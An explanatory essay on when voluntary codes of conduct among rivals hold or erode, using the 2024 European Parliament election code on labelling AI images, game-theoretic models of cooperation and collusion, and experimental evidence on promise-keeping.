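# When voluntary codes of conduct among rivals hold and when they erode

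## What is a voluntary code among rivals, and why would anyone break it?

A voluntary code is a published set of rules that rivals agree to follow although no law requires them to. Political parties sign such codes before elections, and manufacturers write them to cover safety and pollution. In 2023, at the request of the White House, fifteen AI companies accepted eight voluntary commitments on matters such as security and public reporting (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). Each signatory gains if everybody keeps the rules, but because they still compete, each can often gain more by breaking the rules while the others comply.

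On 9 April 2024 ten European political parties signed International IDEA's *Code of Conduct for the 2024 European Parliament Elections* (2024). International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democratic elections, developed the code with the parties and the European Commission. One of its fourteen commitments allowed AI-generated material only if it was clearly labelled. The code was voluntary and set no penalty, and parties had a reason to break it. An image generator can, in seconds, produce a picture of crowds pouring over a border, but a label telling voters that the scene never happened makes the picture much less persuasive. A party that drops the label while the other nine keep theirs can therefore alarm voters more effectively than its rivals.

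Identity and Democracy, a far-right alliance and one of the ten signatories, used such images. DFRLab, a research group that investigates disinformation, identified dozens of them in *Far-right parties employed generative AI ahead of European Parliament elections* (2024) and found a label on only one. It called nearly all of these posts violations of the code, which is probably too strong. DFRLab reports that the alliance had been publishing AI images since October 2023, six months before it signed, and doesn't separately count those published after the signing.

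### From a word of honour to a statute

International IDEA's *Code of Conduct for Political Parties Campaigning in Democratic Elections* (1999) defines a code as "a set of rules of behaviour for political parties and their supporters" in an election, to which the parties "ideally will voluntarily agree" and which may later become law. The definition also fits chemical manufacturers or AI developers if "firms" replaces "political parties". It includes the word "ideally" because some codes are imposed on the parties. An election commission may write one, or a legislature may put one directly into the electoral law.

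Some promises of restraint are much more binding than others. The weakest is a spoken word of honour, which rests on the speaker's reputation. A signed text is firmer. *Dialogues on Voluntary Codes of Conduct for Political Parties in Elections* (Monney and Valladares Molleda, 2017) compares it to a contract between the signatories, though one that binds them only ethically. Some codes add a referee, such as the committee in Tunisia in 2014 that could publicly denounce a party for a violation. The strongest codes are part of the law, so courts or election authorities can impose fines or strike a party off the register. The ACE Project, an online reference work on elections, notes that they can also disqualify a candidate.

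The same duty can move along this scale. Labelling AI images was a promise among ten parties in 2024. Under the EU's AI Act, labelling deepfakes becomes a legal duty from 2 August 2026, according to IDPC's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority. A voluntary code can also supplement a binding rule. The Commission has published a new one, which Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, describes as a set of practical steps for meeting the legal duty.

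Rivals may prefer a voluntary code to a statute because a code can cover conduct that is hard to regulate by law. Some party codes include a duty to act with "self-restraint", which the ACE Project notes would be hard to define in law so that anyone could prove a breach. International IDEA observes that parties can also promise one another to give up kinds of speech that a state could not forbid without infringing freedom of expression. But courts don't enforce a voluntary code, so it depends on monitoring, meaning any way for others to learn whether a signatory complied, and on sanctions, meaning any penalty the signatories and the public can impose for a breach. The sanction is usually public exposure. Monney and Valladares Molleda concede that some parties care little about a reputation for ethical conduct, and exposure is a weak sanction against those parties.

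### Two games

In game theory, a player who breaks the code defects, whether the others comply and the player gains an advantage or both sides break it. The table below gives the payoffs for two rivals who have signed a code, with the row party's payoff before the comma. The numbers are conventional ones, also used in New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma*, and only their order matters for the basic argument.

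| | Rival complies | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Party complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Party defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If its rival complies, a party earns 3 by complying and 5 by defecting. If the rival defects, the party earns 0 by complying and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns more in both cases. The rival faces the same payoffs, and signing a code does not change them, so two parties that reason correctly both defect and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by complying. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that any payoffs produce it if defecting alone earns more than joint compliance, joint compliance more than joint defection, and joint defection more than complying alone.

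The 0 for complying alone matters as much as the 5 for defecting alone, because a party that complies alone does worse than the 1 it would have had with no code. The philosopher Philip Pettit singled out dilemmas in which a lone defector leaves the others worse off in this way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they often arise among competitors who have agreed to forgo unfair advantages. Most codes in this field fit that description fairly well. A signatory may therefore break its word for fear of complying alone, even if it doesn't much want the 5.

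If the 5 becomes a 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, compliance earns 3 against a complying rival, while defection earns only 2. Against a defecting rival, defection still earns 1 and compliance 0. Each party now wants to do whatever the other does, and both prefer to comply together. This is an assurance game, also known as the stag hunt, after a story of two hunters who can catch a stag only if neither leaves to chase a hare.

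How confident a party must be that its rival will comply depends on what it would earn by defecting alone. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the rival's compliance. Complying earns 3*p* on average, and defecting earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so complying is better when *p* exceeds one half. If defecting alone earned 2.8, *p* would have to exceed five sixths. With the original payoff of 5, defecting earns 1 + 4*p*, which is more than 3*p* at every value of *p*, so defecting is better however confident the party is.

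The two games therefore need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected penalty for defection must exceed the 2 points it gains over joint compliance, so the size of the sanction depends on the monitoring. If observers catch one breach in four, the sanction must exceed 8 points. (Rivals who face each other repeatedly can also retaliate later, which changes the calculation.) In the assurance game, a sanction of that size is mostly wasted effort. The parties lack good evidence about each other, which regular meetings or open records can supply. International IDEA's 1999 model code includes a standing committee where the parties discuss common concerns. Such a committee might be all the code needs in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma its members could make sincere-sounding promises and then break them. The two remedies can also work together. A penalty of 3 that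 falls only on a party that cheats alone reduces its payoff from 5 to 2, below the 3 it gets from joint compliance, so each party then needs only confidence that the other will comply.

It is often unclear which game real rivals are playing. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for AI capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safety practices as a stag hunt. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) is more pessimistic about safety practices, since safety spending is a cost that rivals can undercut. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) lists five conditions that favour cooperation among developers and closely match the table: a large shared gain from joint compliance (the 3), a heavy shared loss from joint defection (the 1), little advantage in defecting alone (the 5), little exposure for a developer that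 complies alone (the 0), and high trust (*p*). The paper adds that developers may think their interests are more opposed than they are. If so, accurate information about the payoffs could replace a sanction.

### How a code loses its effect

Erosion is the loss of a code's effect, and it takes four forms. One is an open breach, in which a signatory does what the code forbids in plain view, as when party workers tear down a rival's posters in the town square. The other signatories can see the breach and respond.

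Rivals cannot respond to a breach they don't know about. Breaches of labelling rules are especially easy to miss, because the missing label is what would have told people what they were looking at. AI Forensics' *Artificial Elections* (2024) found 51 AI-generated images in the accounts of French parties during that year's European and legislative campaigns. None was labelled, and users did not raise the matter in the comments. No French party appears among the national signatories of the 2024 code, so these images are poor evidence of broken promises, but they do suggest how easily a signatory could have broken one unnoticed.

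Weakened wording is harder to classify, since the signatory may comply fully with the new text. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced changes in AI developers' safety frameworks, which state how they will test and handle dangerous models. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The developers' own accounts of the revisions left out 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. Language models did the coding and no independent human coder repeated it, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain. A weakening is also not always a retreat, because, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes, a developer may have learned that its original commitment was badly calibrated, or may change its public text without changing its internal practice.

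Withdrawal is the last form. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, points out that a firm can escape punishment under a voluntary programme by leaving it. This limits the sanctions such a programme can impose, because a signatory will not accept a penalty worse for it than quitting.

A code can also fail without any of these events, through symbolic compliance, in which a signatory adopts the code's outward forms but doesn't change its conduct. For example, a company might set up a safety committee that never delays a product. Free riding means benefiting from other people's restraint without contributing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that an AI company gains when its competitors improve their security, but the company would rather not pay for its own. Adverse selection occurs when a code without checks tends to attract members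 who want its good name without its duties. Lenox reports that dirtier American chemical firms were more likely to join Responsible Care, an industry code that for its first decade let members monitor themselves and had no record of expelling anyone.

### Knowing whether a code did anything

Full compliance with a code may mean very little, because the code may require nothing that its signatories would not have done without it. The opening commitment in the European parties' code of 2024 was to comply with existing rules and norms, which the parties already had to do where those rules were law. The ACE Project criticizes election codes that consist of platitudes, such as a 1994 Malawian rule that parties must use acceptable language.

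Comparing signatories with non-signatories does not settle whether a code works, because rivals choose whether to sign. If the well-behaved sign first, the code will appear to work even when it does nothing. Adverse selection, in which the badly behaved are more likely to sign, makes a code look less effective than it is. So does a pattern the ACE Project describes, in which codes are least respected where people need them most. A country that adopts a code because it fears violence may well see more of it than a calm neighbour without a code, even if the code prevents some.

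The effect of a code is the difference between what happened and what would have happened to the same rivals without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers have to estimate it. One way is to measure the change among signatories from before to after signing, then subtract the change among similar non-signatories over the same period. Suppose the signatories of a pollution code cut their emissions from 100 units to 80, while comparable firms outside the code cut theirs from 100 to 75. Signing was then associated with a smaller cut. The research on Responsible Care that Lenox summarises made roughly this kind of comparison. It found no evidence that members reduced toxic emissions faster than non-members, and weak evidence that they reduced them more slowly than comparable firms.

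For the European code of 2024, the equivalent would be a count of labelled and unlabelled AI images from all ten signatories before and after 9 April, compared with the same count for parties that did not sign. DFRLab's figures cover only one of the ten. That alliance labelled one image among dozens, so the code probably did little for labelling there, though the alliance might have published even more such images without it.

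Even a careful comparison of signatories with non-signatories can overstate what a code achieved, because the two groups compete with each other. Non-signatories may behave worse because the signatories are holding back. For example, a party outside the code can use unlabelled images to win votes that its competitors have given up. Choosing at random which individual firms or parties get a code would remove the problem of self-selection but not this one. Researchers would need to choose whole contests at random, such as separate districts or markets, and give the code to every rival in some of them and to none in the rest.

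## When is keeping a promise in a rival's own interest?

Two rivals that face each other only once in a prisoner's dilemma will both break the code. But most rivals meet again. Political parties fight the next election and firms compete for the same customers every week, so a rival that breaks the code now can expect the other to stop complying later. That expectation can make compliance worthwhile even if no court or referee enforces the code.

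Suppose each party complies until one defects, and from then on both defect in every round. Game theorists call this a trigger strategy. Let T be the payoff from defecting alone (5 in the table above), R the payoff from joint compliance (3) and P the payoff from joint defection (1). The discount factor, d, is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a party puts on the next round relative to this one. If d is 0.8, a point in the next round is worth 0.8 of a point now, and a point in the round after that is worth 0.64.

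A party that always complies earns R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). A party that defects now earns T once and P in every later round, or T + dP/(1 − d). Complying is at least as good when

R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives R ≥ (1 − d)T + dP, which rearranges to

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5 for defecting alone, 3 for joint compliance and 1 for joint defection, the threshold discount factor is 2/4, or 0.5. A party that defects gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in every later round. Those later losses are worth 2 points today at a discount factor of 0.5, and 8 points at 0.8. If the payoff for defecting alone were 9 instead of 5, the threshold would rise to 0.75. If the payoff for joint defection were 2 instead of 1, the threshold would rise to about 0.67, because the parties would have less to lose from the collapse of the code.

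Economists worked out much of this theory for firms that keep prices high without an enforceable agreement. Such an arrangement harms customers, but the firms face the same temptation as signatories of a code. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) derives the same threshold of 0.5 for two identical firms and shows that, if d reflects only the interest rate, this corresponds to a rate of 100% per period. A firm that borrows at 5% a year has an annual discount factor of about 0.95, so ordinary financial impatience is rarely enough to explain a broken code, and usually something else has led the firm to give less weight to future profits.

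### Delay, uncertain survival and extra rivals

Slow detection is one example. If a cheater collects the 5 for *k* rounds before its rival responds, the same algebra gives d to the power *k* ≥ 0.5. With *k* = 3, d must be at least 0.79, and with *k* = 12 it must be at least 0.94. A code whose members report once a year is therefore harder to sustain than one with monthly reports, even if both eventually expose every breach. Ivaldi and colleagues describe how the US government exploited this by buying vaccines in bulk. Larger, less frequent auctions gave suppliers more to gain from undercutting each other and made rivals wait longer to retaliate.

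The rivalry may also end. If it ends after each round with probability *q*, d(1 − *q*) replaces d, because the next round counts only if it happens. With a 20% chance of ending, a party needs a discount factor of 0.625 instead of 0.5. If *q* is above one half, no discount factor is high enough. Market growth has the opposite effect, because it makes future cooperation worth more than cooperation today.

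Price agreements are harder to keep when there are more rivals. Suppose *n* equal firms share a profit of 1 in each period. Each earns 1/*n* per period by complying, while a firm that slightly undercuts the rest earns 1 once and then nothing, because a price war follows. Compliance requires (1/*n*)/(1 − *d*) ≥ 1, or *d* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*, where *d* is the discount factor. The threshold is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten, so at a discount factor of 0.6, two firms could keep their price up indefinitely but three could not. This is an extreme case, since the cheater takes every customer at once. A party that publishes one unlabelled image doesn't win all its rivals' voters, so the threshold for an election code need not rise as steeply with the number of parties.

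Inequality among rivals can also make an agreement harder to sustain. A firm with a 30% market share needs a discount factor of at least 0.7 to keep its promise, because it has less to lose from a price war than a larger rival and more customers to steal. A firm with much lower costs than its rival can also be hard to hold to an agreement, because it can still make money in a price war, so the threat of one does little to deter it.

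### Adding a referee

Some codes let a referee, as well as the rivals, punish breaches. Suppose the referee catches a breach with probability *p* and imposes a penalty F, such as a fine or a public reprimand that loses votes. In a single round, the expected penalty, *p*F, must match the 2 points that a party gains by defecting against a complying rival. Against a defecting rival, defection gains only 1 point, so an expected penalty of 1 is enough.

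A moderate expected penalty, between 1 and 2, gives each party a reason to do the opposite of what its rival does. Suppose the penalty is 1.5. If its rival complies, a party earns 3.5 by defecting and 3 by complying, so it defects. If its rival defects, it earns −0.5 by defecting and 0 by complying, so it complies. The likely result is that one party, which may be the more timid one, keeps the code while the other exploits it and pays the occasional fine.

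A weak penalty still helps when the rivals meet repeatedly. If the rival sees every breach but the referee can prove only some of them, the condition becomes d ≥ (T − R − *p*F)/(T − P). An expected penalty of 0.8 points is far too small to deter a breach in a single round, but it lowers the required discount factor from 0.5 to 0.3 because the fear of retaliation then has to provide only part of the deterrent.

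### Punishment when nobody cheated

So far the rivals have always known who complied. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that lack this information. Each firm knows its own output and the market price, but the price also depends on demand, which no firm observes directly. A low price might mean that a rival overproduced or that customers bought less.

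The firms agree on a trigger price. While the price stays above it, each produces its small share of the monopoly output. If the price falls below it for any reason, they all return to competitive output for a fixed number of periods and then resume cooperating. A firm that secretly overproduced would earn more today but would make a costly punishment more likely. If the firms set the trigger price and the length of the punishment correctly, these two effects balance and no firm overproduces.

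Punishments still occur because demand sometimes falls. Every firm can work out that its rivals complied and that weak demand caused the low price. Firms carry out the punishment anyway, because overproducing would become profitable if they ignored low prices. In Green and Porter's numerical illustration, a trade association publishes prices weekly, and each week the price has a 2.5% chance of being below the trigger. The industry then has about one ten-week punishment a year, although no firm ever breaks the agreement.

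The more often false alarms occur, the longer punishments must last to deter cheating. Using the payoffs in the table, let d be 0.8, and suppose that every real breach sets off an alarm but that an alarm also sounds in some rounds when both parties complied. If false alarms occur in 10% of those rounds, punishments must last two rounds, and the parties spend about a sixth of their time punishing each other. At 30%, punishments must last five rounds and take up 60% of the time. Above 37.5%, no punishment is long enough to deter cheating, because false alarms interrupt cooperation so often that the parties have too little to lose by cheating.

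A month of mutual smears is therefore weak evidence that a code has failed, or even that anyone broke it first, since the smears may be part of how the code works. Permanent punishment would be needlessly harsh here because a false alarm would eventually end cooperation between two honest parties. In the model, however, rivals cannot tell who broke the code. If signatories can identify the violator from the code's records, they can punish that signatory alone and avoid a general breakdown.

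### When the immediate prize is largest

The temptation to cheat also varies from one round to the next. In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, Rotemberg and Saloner (1986) considered firms that all see how strong demand is before setting their prices. Undercutting rivals is more profitable in a boom because the market is unusually large, but the punishment is no harsher because it comes later, when demand will probably be closer to average.

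Suppose every payoff in the table is 50% higher in half of all rounds (booms) and 50% lower in the other half. Defecting in a boom gains 3 points instead of 2 but still loses an average of 2 points in each later round, so the required discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Ivaldi and colleagues add that a predictable cycle is worse for cooperation than random variation. Cooperation is hardest to sustain just as a recession begins, when demand is still high and everyone expects it to fall. The last weeks of a close election may be similar, because votes are especially valuable then and the next contest is years away.

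In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, firms respond to a boom by lowering the agreed price until undercutting it is no longer worthwhile, so they never have to carry out a punishment. Their earlier working paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), also considers firms that can choose only between the full monopoly price and open competition. Cooperation among those firms fails when demand is high, as they expect.

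A rigid code may therefore collapse in conditions that a more flexible one would survive. Weakened wording may not be a sign of erosion, because signatories who relax a rule under pressure might be saving the rest of the code, though they might also just be giving in to temptation. One way to tell is to check whether the original rule returns when the pressure eases, as the agreed price does in Rotemberg and Saloner's model.

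### What a promise adds

Two parties could comply without promising anything if the discount factor is high enough, and signing a document won't help if it is too low. A promise can still matter because the same payoffs allow several equilibria. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Joint compliance under the trigger strategy is one, but so is joint defection in every round. The table below shows the total payoffs over all rounds when d is 0.8.

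| | Rival follows the trigger strategy | Rival always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Party follows the trigger strategy** | 15, 15 | 4, 9 |
| **Party always defects** | 9, 4 | 5, 5 |

Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, because each party now does best by doing whatever its rival does. Its choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to cooperate. At a discount factor of 0.8, a party should follow the trigger strategy if it thinks there is at least a one-in-seven chance that its rival will do so too. At 0.6 the chance must be at least one half, and at exactly 0.5 the party must be certain. If the discount factor is 0.6 and each party thinks the other is 40% likely to cooperate, both defect. If a public signing raises that figure to 60%, both comply, although no payoff has changed.

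A signature may not deserve that much belief. Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that are free to send and bind nobody. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) apply two tests to such a message. It is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, has a reason to carry it out. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants others to believe it only when it is true. "I will comply" fails both tests in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, because the speaker would defect even if believed and wants the rival to comply whether or not the speaker does.

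In the repeated game, the promise passes the first test because a party that expects its rival to follow the trigger strategy earns 15 by doing the same and only 9 by always defecting. It fails the second because a party that has already decided to defect also wants the rival to believe its promise, since it would then earn 9 instead of 5. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded from a similar example that players should disregard such talk. Farrell and Rabin find his argument forceful but suspect that talk would still do a good deal to help the players cooperate. Their view seems more plausible for parties that are unsure of each other than for parties with good reason to expect cheating.

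A large enough penalty would make the promise pass both tests. Farrell and Rabin note that an invitation to cooperate becomes self-signalling if a party that cheats ends up sufficiently worse off than if cooperation had never begun. In the table, a cheater gets 9 points, 4 more than it would have had with no code. If the expected penalty exceeded 4 points, which is twice the penalty needed to deter a breach in a single round, a party would invite its rival into the code only if it meant to comply.

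A written code also defines compliance. Ivaldi and colleagues ask whether a Christmas promotion would break an unspoken understanding not to cut prices. Firms that have never discussed it could honestly disagree, and one might start a price war over a promotion the other thought harmless. A written code can specify, for example, that promotions of up to two weeks are allowed.

The number of possible outcomes seriously limits the theory. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any pattern that gives each of them more on average than it could secure by itself, which here is 1 point a round. The pattern can be lopsided, with one party complying in every round while the other breaks the code in every fourth, for averages of 2.25 and 3.5 points. The inequality above shows when full compliance is possible, but not that rivals will reach it. Ivaldi and colleagues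 acknowledge that economic theory offers little help in predicting which outcome a particular industry will settle on.

### "I will if you will"

Farrell and Rabin discuss a firm that tells its rival, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine". They read this as a proposal that both firms adopt the trigger strategy. The promise is conditional, and the condition gives the rival a reason to comply. An unconditional promise would remove the threat of retaliation. If a party promised to keep the code whatever happened, and its rival believed it, the rival would earn 5 in every round by defecting and only 3 by complying.

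Making a promise conditional also makes it safer. If a party complies only as long as its rival does, a rival that cheats from the start can make it lose at most one round, scoring 0 instead of 1. But if each party promises to comply only after the other has, both can keep their promises without ever complying. They can solve this by agreeing on a common starting date, or one party can risk that single point by going first.

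A competitor clause lets a signatory relax its promise if rivals do not match it. The clause supports a code when a rival can avoid triggering it by complying and everyone can see whether the rival has complied. Otherwise, it can become an excuse for relaxing the promise. If the clause also applies when an outsider who never signed ignores the rule, a signatory could lose its rivals' cooperation even if it complies. It then has less reason to comply, just as it would if the rivalry were more likely to end.

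The more signatories a code has, the more likely it is that at least one will appear to break the rules. If each of ten signatories has a 2% chance per round of appearing to do so, there is an 18% chance per round that at least one will. If a single apparent breach permanently releases everyone from the code, the discount factor needed to sustain cooperation in the basic game rises from 0.5 to about 0.61, even if no signatory ever cheats.

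Much also depends on who decides whether the condition has been met. A party that wants to leave can claim that its rival cheated, and if outsiders cannot check the claim, its reputation will suffer little. A better clause would name an observable event and let someone other than the party leaving judge whether it happened. It would also suspend the duty for a fixed time instead of cancelling it, as the firms in Green and Porter's model do with their cooperation after a low price.

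### Threats that both sides would rather drop

Under the trigger strategy, both parties defect permanently after a breach, which also punishes the party that was cheated. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubt that two players who can talk would go through with this. After a breach, each party expects to earn 1 point a round. The cheater can propose forgetting the breach and returning to 3 points each, and the victim would gain by agreeing. But the threat doesn't deter a cheater who foresees this. The regular meetings that help signatories build confidence can therefore also weaken deterrence by making forgiveness too easy.

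Farrell and Maskin's remedy is a punishment that the victim has no reason to cancel. The cheater must comply for a while as the victim defects, and then both return to complying. With d at 0.8, one round of punishment is enough to deter cheating. Permanent compliance is worth 15 points, while cheating brings 5, then 0 during the punishment, then 3 in every later round, which is worth 14.6 in total. The cheater accepts the punishment because doing so is worth 12 points, while refusing for one round and being punished in the next is worth 10.6. The victim earns 5 points during the punishment, compared with 3 if both returned to complying at once.

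Allowing players to renegotiate doesn't make cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma any harder. In *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) credit Eric van Damme with showing that cooperation survives at exactly the same discount factors with or without renegotiation. They add that in most other games, including some standard models of competing firms, the possibility of renegotiation does limit how much cooperation the players can sustain.

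The remedy is also difficult to apply to many real codes. A party that has attacked its opponents' rallies is unlikely to agree to stand by while they attack one of its own, and nobody else would want that either. Compensation is a more practical equivalent. The offending party might give up some of its broadcast time to the victim, which penalizes the offender and gives the victim a reason to insist on the remedy. The victim has no such reason if the code provides only for a joint condemnation or for all parties to abandon the code.

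### A prize that ends the contest

All of these arrangements depend on both parties expecting to deal with each other again. If both know that the tenth round is the last, neither can be punished for what it does then, so both defect. Because they will defect in the tenth round whatever happens in the ninth, they have nothing to lose by defecting in the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An uncertain ending avoids this, provided that the chance of another round stays high enough.

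Ivaldi and colleagues apply the idea to innovation. In each period, one of two firms may make a breakthrough that drives the other out of the market. This raises the required discount factor in the same way as any other chance that the rivalry will end, so a breakthrough probability of 20% again gives 0.625. The value of the breakthrough does not affect this factor, because each firm is equally likely to make the discovery whether or not it has cheated on price.

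The result can change if breaking the code also improves a rival's chance of winning. Suppose d is 0.9, and each round has a 10% chance of ending the contest with one rival winning a final prize. The rivals have equal chances if both comply, but one that defects alone raises its chance of being the winner in that round from 50% to 60%. Defection then gains the usual 2 points plus 1% of the prize, but loses about 8.5 points later because cooperation ends. Compliance is still the better choice if the prize is 100 points, but defection is better if it is above about 650. Sharing the prize would narrow the gap between winning and losing, but the rivals would have to promise that too, and the loser could not punish a winner that kept everything because the contest would be over.

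## Do people keep unenforced promises in experiments?

Real people often keep promises that the selfish players of game theory would break. Researchers test this by paying volunteers amounts that depend on their own choices and those of the others in their group. Most of these experiments use a social dilemma, which is a situation like the prisoner's dilemma with any number of players.

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, studied shared resources such as fishing grounds, where one boat's catch leaves less for the others and it is hard to keep anyone out. The title alludes to Thomas Hobbes, who thought that covenants without the sword were only words. Some groups could talk, once or repeatedly, but could not sanction each other. Others could sanction each other repeatedly but not talk, and the rest talked once and could sanction each other afterwards.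 The paper concluded, as its subtitle says, that self-governance is possible. Ostrom later summarised her laboratory work in *Beyond Markets and States*, writing that isolated and anonymous people overuse a shared resource, and that simply letting them talk reduces the overuse and raises their joint earnings.

### How much talking helps

Balliet's *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010) pooled 45 effect sizes from experiments of this sort. People who could communicate cooperated more, by an average of 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation roughly follows a bell curve, the average person in a group that could talk cooperated more than about 84% of people in groups that could not. Sally's 1995 meta-analysis of experiments from 1958 to 1992 also found a significant increase.

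Face-to-face discussion increased cooperation much more than written messages did, by 1.21 standard deviations compared with 0.46. An effect of 0.46 would mean that the average person who exchanged written messages cooperated more than about 68% of those who did not communicate. A code is a written message, so the meetings at which rivals negotiate it may increase compliance more than the published text does.

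Balliet also found that communication helps more in larger groups. This may still be compatible with the theory of price agreements, in which every extra firm makes cheating more tempting. The meta-analysis measured how much talking changes cooperation, and large groups may have more room to improve because they cooperate so little without it. Whether people talked before or during a repeated game made no significant difference.

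Communication can also reduce cooperation. Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2010), in *Communication, Commitment, and Deception in Social Dilemmas*, let strangers make public statements before an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some forms of communication did not increase cooperation, and cooperation fell when players could publicly commit to an action. Players could use their statements to deceive as well as to coordinate.

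### Why a promise might bind

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) explain promise-keeping by guilt. They argue that people dislike disappointing someone who is relying on them, and that a promise matters because it leads the other person to rely on it. Vanberg (2008) emphasises a preference for keeping one's word, whatever the other person expects.

The two explanations differ about a promise that nobody believes. Guilt gives little reason to keep it, because breaking it would let nobody down, but a person who cares about their own word would keep it anyway. The explanations also differ about inherited promises. Suppose a party leader promises a rival not to use personal attacks and then resigns. The rival still expects restraint, so a successor could feel guilty about attacking. But the successor never made the promise, so caring about their own word gives them no reason to keep it.

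### Why cooperation decays

Keeping a promise for ten rounds is harder than keeping it once. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) note in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* that cooperation in standard public goods games, which are prisoner's dilemmas with several players, typically starts fairly high and declines steadily as the game is repeated. Fischbacher and Gächter trace the decline to people who cooperate only if others do.

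Suppose four players each receive 20 tokens a round, and every token contributed to a common fund pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. Contributing a token costs the contributor a net 0.6 tokens but earns the group 1.6. Three players start by contributing 12 tokens each and then match the average of what the other three players gave in the previous round, while the fourth never contributes. The three cooperators each give 12 tokens, then 8, then about 5.3, then 3.6. Within a few rounds, their behaviour looks much the same as that of the one player who was selfish from the start.

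A sanction aimed at the free rider could stop this. Fehr and Gächter studied costly punishment, in which players pay to reduce one another's earnings. In the example, the free rider gains 7.2 tokens by withholding 12. If the other three players each spend 1 token to take away 3, the free rider loses 9 and would have done better to contribute. But each of the three would prefer that the other two pay.

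Standard theory therefore predicts that selfish people won't punish others and that talk won't change their behaviour. Janssen, Lee and Tyson report that punishment and talk both have significant effects, which researchers have replicated in several kinds of social dilemma. *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation Across 18 Societies* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2013) describes a dramatic fall in free riding when people can punish each other.

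Punishment has been less dependable in games that resemble a real shared resource. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* points out that punishment's earlier successes came from games in which each contribution had the same cost and benefit as the last. In a more realistic game where this was not so, punishment increased neither cooperation nor the yield from the resource, whether or not the players could also make informal agreements. The agreements were significantly more effective than punishment. A computerised experiment by Ostrom and others at Arizona State and Indiana universities had a similar result, according to the news report *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010). If rivals can adopt only one of the two, regular talks look safer than mutual penalties, at least if the rivals can already see who complied.

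### Pledges to avert a shared catastrophe

Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether people keep pledges when they know exactly how much restraint the group needs and when they don't. The experiment involved 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, in 40 groups of ten. Climate negotiations inspired the design, but the instructions never mentioned them.

Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips to a joint project. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each of the ten players €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15 on average. The students had €11 for buying chips and another €20 that they could not spend on chips, so that nobody would end up owing money.

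Before contributing, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal contribution. Everyone saw these figures and knew they were not binding. Then all ten chose their actual contributions at the same time. They played five practice rounds, each with different people, and one round for money, so nobody could retaliate later.

In one treatment the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 per player. In another, a computerised spinning wheel chose the threshold after everyone had contributed, with every number from 100 to 200 equally likely. The table shows a player's expected earnings in each case, calculated from the rules of the game and including the €20. Complying means contributing 15 chips when the threshold is known and 20 when it is not, which are the best choices for the group. A defector contributes whatever maximises their own earnings.

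| | Threshold known (150) | Threshold unknown (100–200) |
|---|---|---|
| **All ten comply** | €32.50 | €30.00 |
| **Defecting while nine comply** | €22.75 | €38.00 |
| **All ten defect** | €16.00 | €16.00 |
| **Complying while nine defect** | €10.75 | €6.00 |

With a known threshold, this is an assurance game, because a player who defects alone saves a few euros but triggers the €15 loss. With an unknown threshold, it is a prisoner's dilemma. An extra €1 chip reduces the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer, and the buyer also receives €0.05 from the chip itself. The group gains €2 from the chip, but the buyer gets back only €0.20.

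The experiment had two more treatments, in which the loss varied between €10 and €20. Each treatment had ten groups, and the figures below are averages per group.

| | Chips proposed | Chips pledged | Chips contributed | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold and loss known** | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| **Only loss uncertain** | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| **Only threshold uncertain** | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
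| **Both uncertain** | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Groups that did not know the threshold pledged slightly more than the others but contributed only about half of what they had pledged. When the threshold was known, 98% of the students contributed at least as much as they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82% contributed less than they had pledged, and when the loss from the catastrophe was uncertain too, 75% did. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation.

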